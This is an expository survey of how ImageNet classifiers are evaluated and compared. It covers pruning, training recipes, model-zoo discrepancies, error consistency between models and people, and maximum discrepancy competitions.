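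The identified images are difficult even for an unpruned network, which got 39.8% of a sample of them right, against 76.8% of all validation images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which ones the method had picked out. The participants found several objects in 59% of the identified images and 40% of the others. The task required a fine distinction, such as between rock crab and fiddler crab, in 44% of the identified images and 9% of the others, and the label was wrong or inadequate in 20% and 9%. Blurred or otherwise damaged images were about equally common in both groups. As with cropping, some of the apparent harm from pruning is a switch from one defensible label to another.

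On ImageNet-C, however, pruning caused large losses in accuracy, even though the labels are no more ambiguous for a pruned network than for an unpruned one. Removing 90% of the weights reduced accuracy relative to the unpruned networks by 40% on images with shot noise, a grainy kind of interference, and by 8% on images with changed brightness.

Pruned networks usually get further training to recover their accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, gave an unpruned copy of a ViT-B/16 the same further training as the pruned versions. The extra training alone changed how selectively single neurons respond to a class about as much as pruning did. Researchers who compare a pruned network only with the original can therefore mistake effects of the extra training for effects of pruning.

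Zhang also removed 70% of the weights with no further training and tested where the damage came from. For each class, the study had already located the parts of the unpruned network that decisions about that class depended on. Restoring the removed weights in those parts undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number elsewhere.

ImageNet's classes have similar numbers of training images, which is rare in practice. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) tested four pruning methods on two medical image collections and found that rare classes lost more accuracy than common ones, and lost it earlier. Random pruning did worst, and SNIP, which uses training gradients to choose which weights to remove, did best. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) found that in small networks for detecting computer intrusions,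 most of the damage was avoidable and came from a recipe that prunes layer by layer. This doesn't overturn the results of Hooker and colleagues, because the usual software for pruning large image networks doesn't prune the first layer.

### Four points from the recipe

Changes to the training procedure can move accuracy by much more than the seed. Wightman and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 architecture and the test size of 224 by 224 pixels, and searched for better training settings. An epoch is one pass through the training images:

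| Training recipe | Epochs | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet paper | 90 | 75.3% |
| PyTorch library | 90 | 76.1% |
| A3 | 100 | 78.1% |
| A2 | 300 | 79.8% |
| A1 | 600 | 80.4% |

A1 takes 110 hours to train on four V100 GPUs and A3 takes 15, but the finished networks take the same computation to run. The new recipes use stronger augmentation, including Mixup, which blends two photographs, and CutMix, which pastes part of one into another. They also replace the usual training objective, which assigns the classes probabilities that sum to 1, with a separate yes-or-no question for each class. A picture blended from a dog and a cat then counts fully as both. The A2 recipe reached 79.85% accuracy with this objective, against 79.31% for the best version with the usual one. The effects of mixing images this way differ from class to class, according to *The Effects of Mixed Sample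 Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023).

Training ResNet-50 with A1 instead of PyTorch's recipe raises its accuracy by 4.3 points, or 2,150 validation images. This puts it ahead of ResNet-152 with its older weights (78.3%), which needs nearly three times as many multiply-adds. When ResNet-152 is also trained with A1, it reaches 82.0% and is again more accurate than ResNet-50.

Giving every architecture the same recipe doesn't make a comparison fair either. A1 lowered the accuracy of ViT-B from the published 81.8% to 80.4%. Wightman and colleagues also tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a ViT with about as many parameters, using 300 epochs for both:

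| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| Recipe tuned for DeiT-S | 79.2% | 80.4% |

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 was more accurate than DeiT-S when both were trained with the ResNet-50 recipe, and the reverse held with the DeiT-S recipe. On ImageNetV2, DeiT-S was more accurate with both recipes, but by only 0.2 points with the ResNet-50 recipe (68.1% against 67.9%). The fairest comparison would train each network with the best possible recipe for it, but finding those recipes would take too much computation.

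A training recipe that raised ImageNet accuracy helped much less on other tasks. The A1 weights beat the PyTorch weights by 4.3 points on ImageNet, but by only 0 to 0.7 points when Wightman and colleagues fine-tuned both networks on five other datasets. Fine-tuning evens out some of the difference, and several of these datasets leave little room for improvement. On a flower dataset, for example, both networks score 97.9%.

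Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s trained by different methods. They measured each network's shape bias and two kinds of preference for fine or coarse detail, and found that these measurements were not enough to predict how well the networks generalised overall.

### One name in four model collections

Most developers download trained networks from public collections, often called model zoos, and choose them by name. *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (Montes, Peerapatanapokin et al., 2022) compared 36 image classification architectures across four of these collections: Torchvision, Keras Applications, TensorFlow Model Garden and ONNX Model Zoo. It used the collections' reported accuracies and its own operation counts.

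For 12 of the 35 architectures with a reported top-1 accuracy, the highest and lowest figures differed by more than 0.96 percentage points, and the largest gap was 2.62 points. Keras listed its ResNet-152 at 76.6%, while Torchvision listed its own at 78.31%. Even Torchvision's smaller ResNet-101, at 77.37%, was more accurate than Keras's ResNet-152. Montes and colleagues did not rerun the tests, so some of these gaps may come from how each collection prepares its test images.

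Cost varied as well, by more than 10% for eight architectures. The reasons were not subtle:

- ONNX offered SqueezeNet 1.1 under the name SqueezeNet 1.0. Torchvision's real SqueezeNet 1.0 needs 2.31 times as many operations.
- TensorFlow Model Garden ran its ResNet V2 networks on images of 299 by 299 pixels, while the original paper used 224 by 224.
- Keras built ResNet V2 50 with larger steps between filter positions in some layers. It needs 3.49 billion operations and reports 76% accuracy, against 4.12 billion and 75.81% for the ONNX version.

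In the Keras example, the change from the published design reduced the network's computation and slightly increased its accuracy. Torchvision's AlexNet also differs from the original, with 64 filters in its first layer instead of 96.

An accuracy score applies to a specific checkpoint, tested at a given input size with given image preparation, not to an architecture in general. A paper that compares against "ResNet-50" needs to state which weights it used and where they came from.

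## Which images two classifiers get wrong together

The number of images that only one of two classifiers gets right shows how much their mistakes differ, but it also depends on their accuracy. Two models at 76% accuracy can differ in correctness on up to 48% of images, while two at 95% can differ on at most 10%. To compare pairs fairly, researchers need a measure that accounts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

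### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed such a measure, error consistency, in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans*. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if the models' errors were independent, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) for accuracies p and q. A κ of 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same images. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap as much as independent errors would, and a negative κ means they overlap less.

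Suppose two models are each 80% accurate, and on 90% of images they are either both right or both wrong. By chance, both would be right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. κ is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. κ does not depend on which wrong label each model gives, so if one model calls a fox a wolf and the other calls it a teapot, they still count as agreeing.

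Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had compared several models with a ResNet-50 of 76.5% accuracy, and their counts convert to these values of κ:

| Compared with the ResNet-50 | κ |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained again from a new random start | 0.76 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.60 |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | 0.40 |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | 0.37 |

Training the same network twice gives a κ well below 1, so 0.76 is a more realistic benchmark for "the same model". Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that models' errors were less correlated the more their training methods differed, and least correlated when the models were trained on different datasets. They were interested in this because an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, can only correct a mistake that some of its members don't make.

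Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, showed that when two models are equally accurate, κ can be read as the probability that one copies the other's answer. If the second model copies the first one's answer with probability c, and otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy, the two agree on every copied answer and on the rest only by chance. The observed agreement is then c + (1 − c) × expected agreement, and putting this into the formula gives κ = c. In the example above, the second model behaves as if it copied 69% of its answers and agreed by chance on 68% of the others.

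When two models' accuracies differ, κ can't reach 1. If one model is 90% accurate and the other 60%, they must differ in correctness on at least 30% of images. The observed agreement is then at most 70% and the expected agreement is 58%, so κ can't exceed (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.29, even if the weaker model misses every image that the stronger one misses. A model that gets every image right has a κ of 0 with any imperfect model. A low κ is therefore only informative if the accuracies are close.

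### CNNs make similar mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared 16 CNNs from PyTorch's collection on three kinds of altered picture: cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes. On all three, the CNNs were more consistent with one another than people were. Networks from the same family tended to have a higher κ, but the highest κ on the line drawings, 0.79, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which connect their layers differently and have very different numbers of them.

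All of these CNNs were trained on ImageNet's labels. A follow-up study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), compared the effects of changing the training images and changing the architecture. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was less consistent with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet than with a CNN of a different architecture trained on ImageNet. This fits the table above, where the two models trained on captions have the lowest values.

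### Trivial and impossible images

Part of the similarity could come from the images instead of the models. If a photograph shows a zebra in an empty field, any decent classifier will get it right, whatever method it uses. Meding and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, tested this idea. They trained 13 variants of ResNet-18, changing such things as the random seed, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and the architecture. The variants had a κ of about 0.7 with one another. The researchers then sorted the ImageNet validation images by how many models got them right:

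| | Trivial (models get them right) | Impossible (models get them wrong) | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 variants of ResNet-18 | 48.2% | 14.3% | 37.5% |
| 11 very different models | 46.0% | 11.5% | 42.5% |

The paper is inconsistent about the definition. A caption requires all the models to agree, while the main text allows one exception.

The 11 different models all classified 23,000 validation images correctly (the "trivial" images) and all misclassified 5,750 (the "impossible" images). If 11 models with 75% accuracy made independent errors, they would all be right on only about 2,100 images, and there would almost certainly be no image that they all got wrong. So some images are much easier than others for every kind of model that Meding and colleagues tested. An image can also be impossible because its label is wrong, since a model that recognises the object is then marked wrong.

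Classifiers also make shared errors outside ImageNet. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports 823 photographs of skin lesions that every tested model misclassified. When the researchers reassigned the errors at random 100,000 times, every model missed the same image in usually only 0 to 3 cases. They note that the shared errors could come from the images themselves or from what the models have in common, such as their training data.

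The percentages in the table depend on how many models are compared. Adding a twelfth model could turn a trivial or impossible image into an ordinary one, but not the reverse. For just two models, such as ResNet-50 and zero-shot CLIP, only about 21% of images would be ordinary. The 42.5% figure describes the group of 11 models, and any two of them will differ on far fewer images.

Meding and colleagues asked nine observers to predict which images were trivial and which were impossible for CNNs, in 149 trials each. The observers were right 81% of the time, which suggests that much of the difficulty is visible in the photograph and not peculiar to how CNNs process it. The test covered only the two extremes, so it doesn't show whether people could rank the images in between.

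### Does κ fall because the models differ?

Meding and colleagues also recalculated κ without the trivial and impossible images, and it fell towards zero. They concluded that these images had masked large differences between models, and argued that the fall was not simply an artefact of the filtering.

With only two models, a negative κ would result entirely from the filtering. Removing every image that two equally accurate models both get right or both get wrong leaves only images on which they disagree, so the observed agreement is 0. Each model is right on half of the remaining images, so the expected agreement is 0.5. κ is therefore (0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −1, even if the two models agreed on 99% of the original images.

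This effect shrinks quickly as the number of models grows, because an image stays in the set if even one model disagrees with the others. For M equally accurate models, the average κ over all pairs can't be lower than −1/(M − 1). This bound is −1 for two models, −0.10 for 11 and −0.08 for 13. The usual effect is smaller. If 11 models with 75% accuracy made independent errors, the filter would remove about 4% of the images and lower the average κ from 0 to −0.015. The circularity that invalidates the test for two models is therefore a minor problem for 11 or 13.

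A second problem doesn't go away with more models. Filtering can't change how many images two models disagree on, because it only removes images on which they agree. Suppose all 13 variants of ResNet-18 have an accuracy of 70%, roughly what that network usually reaches, and every pair has a κ of 0.7:

1. Two variants then disagree on 6,300 of the 50,000 images, or 12.6%.
2. The filter leaves 18,750 images. The 6,300 disagreements are all still there, and now make up 33.6% of the set.
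3. Each variant is right on 58.1% of the remaining images, so independent errors would give disagreement on 48.7% of them.
4. κ is 1 − 33.6/48.7 = 0.31.

The fall in κ from 0.7 to 0.31 follows from the accuracy, the original κ and the number of images removed. With an original κ of 0.6, the same calculation gives 0.08. We should expect a steep fall because 62.5% of the images are trivial or impossible, so the fall is not separate evidence that the models differ.

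A high κ on ImageNet partly reflects the wide range of difficulty in the validation set. On images that are neither trivial nor impossible, knowing that one model is right helps much less in predicting whether another is. But the claim that removing the trivial and impossible images reveals large differences is too strong, because each pair of models disagrees on the same images as before. A cleaner test would use one group of models to identify those images and calculate κ for another group, much as Li split classifiers into two halves to find the hardest backgrounds.

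### Classifiers compared with people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann also calculated κ between CNNs and people, using the ten people's answers from the 2018 cue-conflict study, which had also tested line drawings and silhouettes. On the cue-conflict images, an answer counted as right if it matched the shape:

| Pair, on cue-conflict images | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
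| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S is a network with feedback connections, built to resemble the primate visual system. At the time, it led Brain-Score, a benchmark of how closely networks match brains and behaviour. But its errors were almost as similar to ResNet-50's as a second ResNet-50's might be, and no more like people's than those of AlexNet, from 2012. Across the 16 CNNs, higher ImageNet accuracy went with more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict images or line drawings. On ordinary ImageNet images, it went with less human-like errors.

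The researchers concluded that CNNs and people very probably use different strategies. The near-zero κ values are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the accuracies were so far apart. People were right on about 78% of the cue-conflict images and ResNet-50 on 18%, so κ could not exceed about 0.12. On the line drawings, people were right on 87% and ResNet-50 on 14%, so κ could hardly have exceeded 0.05. The gap in accuracy is itself a difference between CNNs and people, but κ adds little evidence beyond that gap in these two experiments. Silhouettes give a fairer test, since ResNet-50 got 54% right against people's 75%, which allows a κ of up to about 0.55.

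Among four versions of a CNN, κ with people on the cue-conflict images rose from 0.066 to 0.195 as shape bias rose from 20.5% to 81.4%. The cap rose too, because a network that gives more shape answers is also more accurate in this test. This complicates Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann's conclusion that networks which rely on shape make more human-like errors.

### How precise the values are

Klein and colleagues pointed out that studies often published κ without a margin of error. They calculated one by resampling. They drew N images at random, allowing repeats, from a test with N images and calculated κ on the new set. They did this many times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results.

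With 400 images, the interval was about 0.2 wide when the true κ was 0.5, which is about as large as the difference the 2021 study found between people and models. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier, and images on which accuracy is around 75% and not above 90%. When nearly every answer is right, there are few errors to compare and estimates of κ tend to be too low.

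They then applied the method to the data from the 2021 study, in which people and 52 models had classified images with 17 kinds of distortion. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than any model was with them. The best model was a ViT trained with CLIP. But every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the published differences between models could be due to chance. The ranking as a whole was fairly stable. Its average Kendall's tau with the resampled rankings was 0.88, so about 94% of model pairs kept their order (the paper's text gives 88%).

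Klein and colleagues found the same problem on Brain-Score, which ranks models partly by their κ with people. They had to estimate the intervals because the answers to individual images were not available. A CLIP ViT was again first, but any of the top ten could have been second.

These warnings mostly concern experiments with people, who can't label tens of thousands of images. The ImageNet validation set has 125 times as many images as a 400-trial experiment. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of images, an interval of 0.2 would narrow to about 0.02. The difference between EfficientNet-B0 (0.68) and ViT-B/16 (0.60) in the first table is therefore far too large to be due to the choice of images. Retraining the networks could still change it somewhat.

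### Newer models and human errors

The distorted images in the 2021 study range from almost normal to unrecognisable. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) regrouped them by how much they lowered people's accuracy instead of by type of distortion. In the hardest group, people did no better than guessing and agreed much less with one another, so a low κ between people and a model there means very little. In the other groups, models trained on images and text were the most consistently human-like. No model matched the κ between people. The models came closer on a stricter measure, how often two observers choose the same wrong label when both are wrong, and on mildly distorted images several were nearly level with people. The paper doesn't settle whether CNNs or ViTs are more like people, because its abstract and introduction give opposite rankings.

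Newer test sets show a similar gap. On the heavily distorted images of *LAION-C* (2025), κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Only one person labelled each image, so there is no κ between people for comparison. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested classifiers trained to resist small, deliberate changes to an image. On average, two people chose the same category for 81.3% of images, while a person and one of 17 such classifiers did so for 67.3%. The researchers generated the images to make four other robust classifiers disagree, so the gap may be larger than on ordinary photographs.

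The strongest evidence that some models now make human-like errors comes from silhouettes. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes that people had classified in the earlier experiments. The models included ordinary ImageNet classifiers, CLIP models and general-purpose systems that answer questions about images. They compared each model's answers with the share of the ten people who classified each silhouette correctly. κ is 2 × covariance / (1 − expected agreement), where the covariance measures whether the model tends to be right on the silhouettes that more people got right.

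Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the average person, but only four of those 34 matched the average κ between two people, 0.489. Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.6 was the closest to people, and the best models scored between 0.54 and 0.59. The rank correlation between accuracy and κ was only 0.38. SigLIP, which like CLIP learned from images and captions, was more accurate than people but shared few of their errors. A CLIP model was about as accurate as people, and its κ was nearly as high as that of a pair of people.

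Eighty images is far below the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend, and by the same square-root rule would give an interval more than 0.4 wide. The κ between two people also varied widely, from 0.15 to 0.81 among the ten. The results therefore can't rank the leading models, but they show that models can now reach a κ as high as that between people, at least on silhouettes.

### Judgements of similarity

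Another way to compare a classifier with people is to ask which pictures look alike. In *The challenge of representation learning*, Günther, Marelli and Petilli (2023) used five sets of human data. Three were ratings of how similar two ImageNet photographs looked, how similar the objects named by two words looked, and how typical an image was of its label. The other two were response times in tasks where similarity speeds people up or slows them down. Each set covered thousands of items, with 30 answers per item.

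For each layer of each CNN, the researchers represented each photograph as a vector of the layer's values and measured the similarity of two photographs by the angle between their vectors. They then calculated the rank correlation between these similarities and the human data. The layer that best matched the human data overall was in GoogLeNet, a 2015 network with 66.3% ImageNet accuracy. Its correlation with the ratings of image pairs was 0.774. The second-best layer overall was in DarkNet-19, which has 74.0% accuracy, and its correlation with those ratings was 0.740.

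Models of medium accuracy, around 65% and 75%, tended to match best, and the most accurate network in the comparison, Inception-ResNet-v2 at 79.6%, did not have the best layer on any of the five sets. Günther and colleagues suggest that training for accuracy may push networks towards fine details. Mistaking a spotted salamander for a European fire salamander lowers accuracy as much as mistaking it for a toaster, although people would see the two salamanders as nearly identical. They describe this explanation as speculation, and their results apply only to the models they tested, all CNNs published between 2012 and 2019.

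## Searching for images on which two classifiers disagree

VGG16BN, which is VGG-16 with batch normalisation, scores 73.36% on ImageNet and ResNet-34 scores 73.31%, a gap of 25 validation images. Labelling more random photographs would be a slow way to learn how the two networks differ, because both would get most of them right. *I Am Going MAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that needs less labelling, the maximum discrepancy (MAD) competition. Researchers run both networks on a large unlabelled collection, pick the photographs on which the two labels conflict most, and ask people to check only those. If a photograph shows a single object, at least one of two conflicting labels is usually wrong.

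### Choosing 1,650 photographs out of 168,000

Wang and colleagues ran the competition with 11 ImageNet classifiers:

1. They collected 168,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr after 2013, searching for 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.
2. They ran all 11 classifiers on every photograph and recorded the labels and confidences.
3. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they kept the photographs on which both had a confidence of at least 0.8.
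4. They sorted these by the distance between the two labels in WordNet and took the 30 with the largest distance. They allowed at most three with the same predicted label and left out pictures that were not natural photographs.
5. Five graduate students in computer vision answered two yes-or-no questions about each photograph: does it contain the object that one classifier named, and does it contain the object that the other named? The majority decided.

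WordNet arranges concepts in a hierarchy from general to specific. Each link has a weight that halves with every level down, and the distance between two labels is the sum of the weights along the shortest path between them. "Fountain" and "church" are 0.0859 apart, while "drake" and "American coot", both water birds, are 0.0037 apart. A photograph that one network labels a fountain and another a church therefore ranks far above one on which they disagree about the kind of water bird.

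The confidence floor removes mistakes that a network makes with little confidence, which Wang and colleagues consider less informative. It also removes many photographs that show none of the 1,000 classes, for which every label is wrong. The annotators answer yes-or-no questions so that they don't have to choose among 1,000 classes.

The competition requires labeling 30 photographs for each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, or 1,650 in total, whether the pool holds 168,000 photographs or 168 million. A larger pool takes more computer time to search, but it may contain more extreme disagreements. The number to label grows with the number of classifiers. A twelfth classifier would add 11 pairs and therefore 330 photographs. Running the competition on 326 classifiers, the number Hesse and colleagues compared, would require labeling about 1.6 million photographs.

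### From 55 contests to one ranking

For each pair of classifiers, Wang and colleagues divided one classifier's accuracy on the pair's 30 photographs by the other's. They then gave each of the 11 classifiers a score, chosen so that the scores fit all these ratios as well as possible. The scores are the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, which means that each classifier's score is proportional to the sum of its ratios against all classifiers, with each ratio multiplied by that classifier's score.

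Suppose classifier A is twice as accurate as B on their shared photographs, B is twice as accurate as C, and A is four times as accurate as C. These ratios are consistent, so the scores are in the proportion 4 : 2 : 1. If A and C tie instead, no set of scores fits all three ratios. The method then gives A 0.41, B 0.33 and C 0.26, so A still ranks first, but by a smaller margin.

Exactly one of the two classifiers was right on 53.5% of the photographs, both were right on 32.9%, and neither was right on 13.6%. Both can be right when a photograph shows several objects, such as guacamole in a mortar. On average, only about 16 of a pair's 30 photographs distinguish the two classifiers. By McNemar's test, a 12 to 4 win is barely significant at the 5% level, and an 11 to 5 win is not significant. The overall ranking is more reliable because each classifier takes part in ten contests.

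| Classifier | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet rank | MAD rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSL-ResNeXt101-32×48 | 85.44% | 1 | 2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.48% | 2 | 1 |
| PNASNet-5-Large | 82.74% | 3 | 7 |
| NASNet-A-Large | 82.51% | 4 | 4 |
| SENet154 | 81.30% | 5 | 3 |
| WRN101-2 | 78.85% | 6 | 6 |
| SE-ResNet-101 | 78.40% | 7 | 5 |
| ResNeXt101-32×4 | 78.19% | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 9 | 10 |
| VGG16BN | 73.36% | 10 | 9 |
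| ResNet-34 | 73.31% | 11 | 11 |

The paper gives a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two rankings, although the ranks in its table give 0.87. Most of the disagreement comes from PNASNet-5-Large, which drops four places. Without it, the correlation is 0.95, and the only other changes are that four pairs of neighbours swap places. The MAD competition therefore mostly reproduces the ImageNet ranking on newer photographs chosen to be difficult.

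Wang and colleagues checked the ranking by recomputing it with fewer photographs per pair of classifiers. With more than 15 photographs per pair, the correlation with the final ranking stayed above 0.90. This is a weak check because the smaller sets are part of the larger one. The paper gives no margins of error for the ranks, so the swaps between classifiers with adjacent ranks may be due to chance.

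VGG16BN ranks above both ResNet-34 and ResNet-101, although ResNet-101 is 4 points more accurate on ImageNet. From this comparison of one VGG network with two ResNets, Wang and colleagues suggest that "under similar computation budgets" networks like VGG may generalise better to hard images than networks with residual (skip) connections. But the budgets are not similar. VGG-16 needs 15.5 billion multiply-adds, about four times the 3.6 billion that the original ResNet paper gives for ResNet-34 and twice the 7.6 billion it gives for ResNet-101. Wang and colleagues report no running times that might justify the phrase in another sense. Five other residual networks in the table, those with "ResNet", "ResNeXt", "SENet" or "WRN" in their names, all rank above VGG16BN.

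### What the photographs revealed

ImageNet's validation photographs of manhole covers mostly show a single cover in the centre of a fairly plain background. The photographs MAD picked show covers that are partly hidden, oddly coloured or seen from unusual angles. ResNet-34 labelled three of them "Dutch oven", "spider web" and "mailbox", but EfficientNet-B7 labelled all three correctly.

Some classifiers confidently named objects that were not in the picture but often appear in similar scenes. They gave "snorkel" for an underwater scene, "basketball" for a basketball court and "toaster" for toasted bread. Others relied on colour, shape or texture when the rest of the image indicated another class. Of the two top-ranked networks, WSL-ResNeXt101, pretrained on Instagram photographs and their hashtags, tended to label objects in the foreground, while EfficientNet-B7 gave more weight to those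 in the background.

Wang and colleagues give examples of these habits but do not count how often they occur, so the habits are best treated as hypotheses. They could be tested, for instance, by swapping image backgrounds as Xiao and colleagues did.

### Where classifiers differ, but not how often

Suppose two classifiers disagree on 5% of the pool and another two disagree on 20%. Each pair contributes 30 photographs, so the ranking doesn't reflect that the second pair disagrees four times as often. The 30 most extreme photographs could also favour the classifier that does worse on the other disagreements.

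If people checked a random sample of the photographs that two classifiers label differently, MAD could also estimate how often each classifier is right on them, and therefore the gap between their accuracies. Only these photographs can affect the gap, and counting them needs no human labels. Suppose the classifiers disagree on 20% of the pool, and people check a random 300 of those photographs. If only the first classifier is right on 50% of them and only the second on 40%, the estimated accuracy gap on the whole pool is about 0.20 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Checking 300 random photographs from the whole pool would give a standard error of 2.4 points. However, a random sample of disagreements would contain fewer of the striking failures that MAD is good at finding.

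MAD's selection rules also give less weight to confusions between similar classes, because sorting by WordNet distance puts them at the bottom of the list. A network therefore gains little from being better at telling ImageNet's 120 dog breeds apart.

The confidence floor makes the result depend on calibration. An underconfident network reaches 0.8 confidence only on images it is very likely to label correctly, so the floor removes many of its mistakes, while an overconfident network's mistakes get through. Temperature scaling could therefore change a classifier's MAD rank without changing any of its labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their use of confidence is not well grounded. They also note that MAD only compares models with one another and assumes all of them are reasonably good, and they recommend it as a complement to accuracy.

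Searching for disagreement cannot find mistakes that two classifiers share, such as those on the "impossible" images that every model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues report that VGG16BN and ResNet-34 give the same wrong label to 3,149 of the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A. Classifiers can also agree on images that people label differently. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared the labels from eight networks in three families with those from several annotators per image. All eight networks gave the same label on 50.4% of the images in CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs in ten classes, even though the annotators were divided. The figure for FER+, a set of facial expressions, was 33.5%.

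### Later versions of the method

The images that produce the largest disagreements can all be of the same kind. Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2021) found this in *Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, when they applied MAD to ten networks that assign a class to every pixel. The selected images kept showing the same few categories, often with one object filling the frame, so the researchers searched each category separately and excluded objects of unusual size.

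On the resulting 833 images, over 84.7% of the networks' scores were below 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match with the human annotation, although all ten networks had scored above 0.6 on the standard benchmark. Because both networks in a pair usually failed, many of the images did little to separate them. The ranking still changed more than it had for the ImageNet classifiers. BlitzNet, seventh on the benchmark, ranked second at withstanding challenges from the other networks and third at exposing their failures.

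Researchers have since used the method on text. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) ranked eight language models this way, with people as judges and a rule that favours varied questions. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, decided which of two answers was better.

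The reward models agreed with the judge on between 24.9% and 91.6% of their contests. When two models prefer opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so the average is necessarily about 50%. The lowest-scoring model lost three quarters of its contests, which doesn't mean it is wrong three quarters of the time in ordinary use. It ranked much higher on a fixed benchmark, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that the benchmark overstates its robustness, though the judge's own preferences could explain part of the difference.

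A model's result can depend on which other models helped to choose the test. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that, on language tasks, filtering a test set with one model changed the ranking of the others and could make the set unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained network as the filtering model. MAD treats the two models in a pair alike, but its ranking still depends on which models enter, and it would miss any weakness they all share.

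### Does labelling disputed images find the better model?

Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, tested a method closely related to MAD. For each of 26 image and text tasks, they tried to find the most accurate of a group of trained models using few labels. One strategy was to label the examples the models disagreed about most, and another was to label examples at random. After each new label, they measured how much less accurate the model that looked best so far was than the model that was actually best, and added up these differences over the first 100 labels.

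Labelling the most disputed examples did worse than random labelling on 14 of the 26 tasks. On one image task, its total shortfall was 6.9, against 216.6 for random labelling, but on another it was 924.8 against 247.2. Disputed examples are not a representative sample, so the model that does best on them may not be the best overall.

Kay and colleagues' method, CODA, uses disagreement more carefully. It keeps an estimate of how often each model confuses each class with every other class, starting from the models' combined predictions. It then selects the example whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. CODA had the smallest shortfall on 18 of the 26 tasks, and on more than half of the tasks it found a model within one point of the best using fewer than 25 labels. The strongest earlier method, from *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and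 colleagues, 2024), didn't use patterns of agreement between models. CODA did very badly on two text tasks with unbalanced classes, so it isn't a safe default either.

### Generating and describing disagreements

Researchers can also make such images instead of searching a collection for them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until one network confidently classified the image as a 7 and another as a 3. A person can't agree with both networks, so every such image is evidence against at least one of them. Thirty people judged 720 of these images, made with nine classifiers of handwritten digits. When both networks had learned only to map images to labels, the images often looked like no digit at all, which is evidence against both. The model closest to people's judgements was one that learns what each digit looks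 like. Golan and colleagues tested only digits and small photographs in ten classes.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) adjusts the inputs of the image generator Stable Diffusion to raise one classifier's confidence in a class and lower another's. Using the generator keeps the images realistic. Comparing a zero-shot CLIP model with a ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet exposed a weakness in how the CLIP model uses class names. It labelled waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". The paper also found real photographs that produced the same mistakes, so these are not just flaws of the generator. The difference between a ViT-B and a ConvNeXt-B was subtler. Both mislabelled empty wine glasses, the ConvNeXt-B as "goblet" and the ViT-B as "red wine".

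Someone still has to work out what the disputed images have in common. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues automated this step with VisDiff, described in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023). One model captions the images, a language model proposes differences between the two sets of captions, and a CLIP model scores how well each proposed difference separates the two sets of images. They compared a ResNet-50 (75% on ImageNet) with a zero-shot CLIP model (72%) on the 100 classes where CLIP had the largest lead. The images that only CLIP got right tended to show close-ups of everyday objects, brand names and product labels, or people handling objects.

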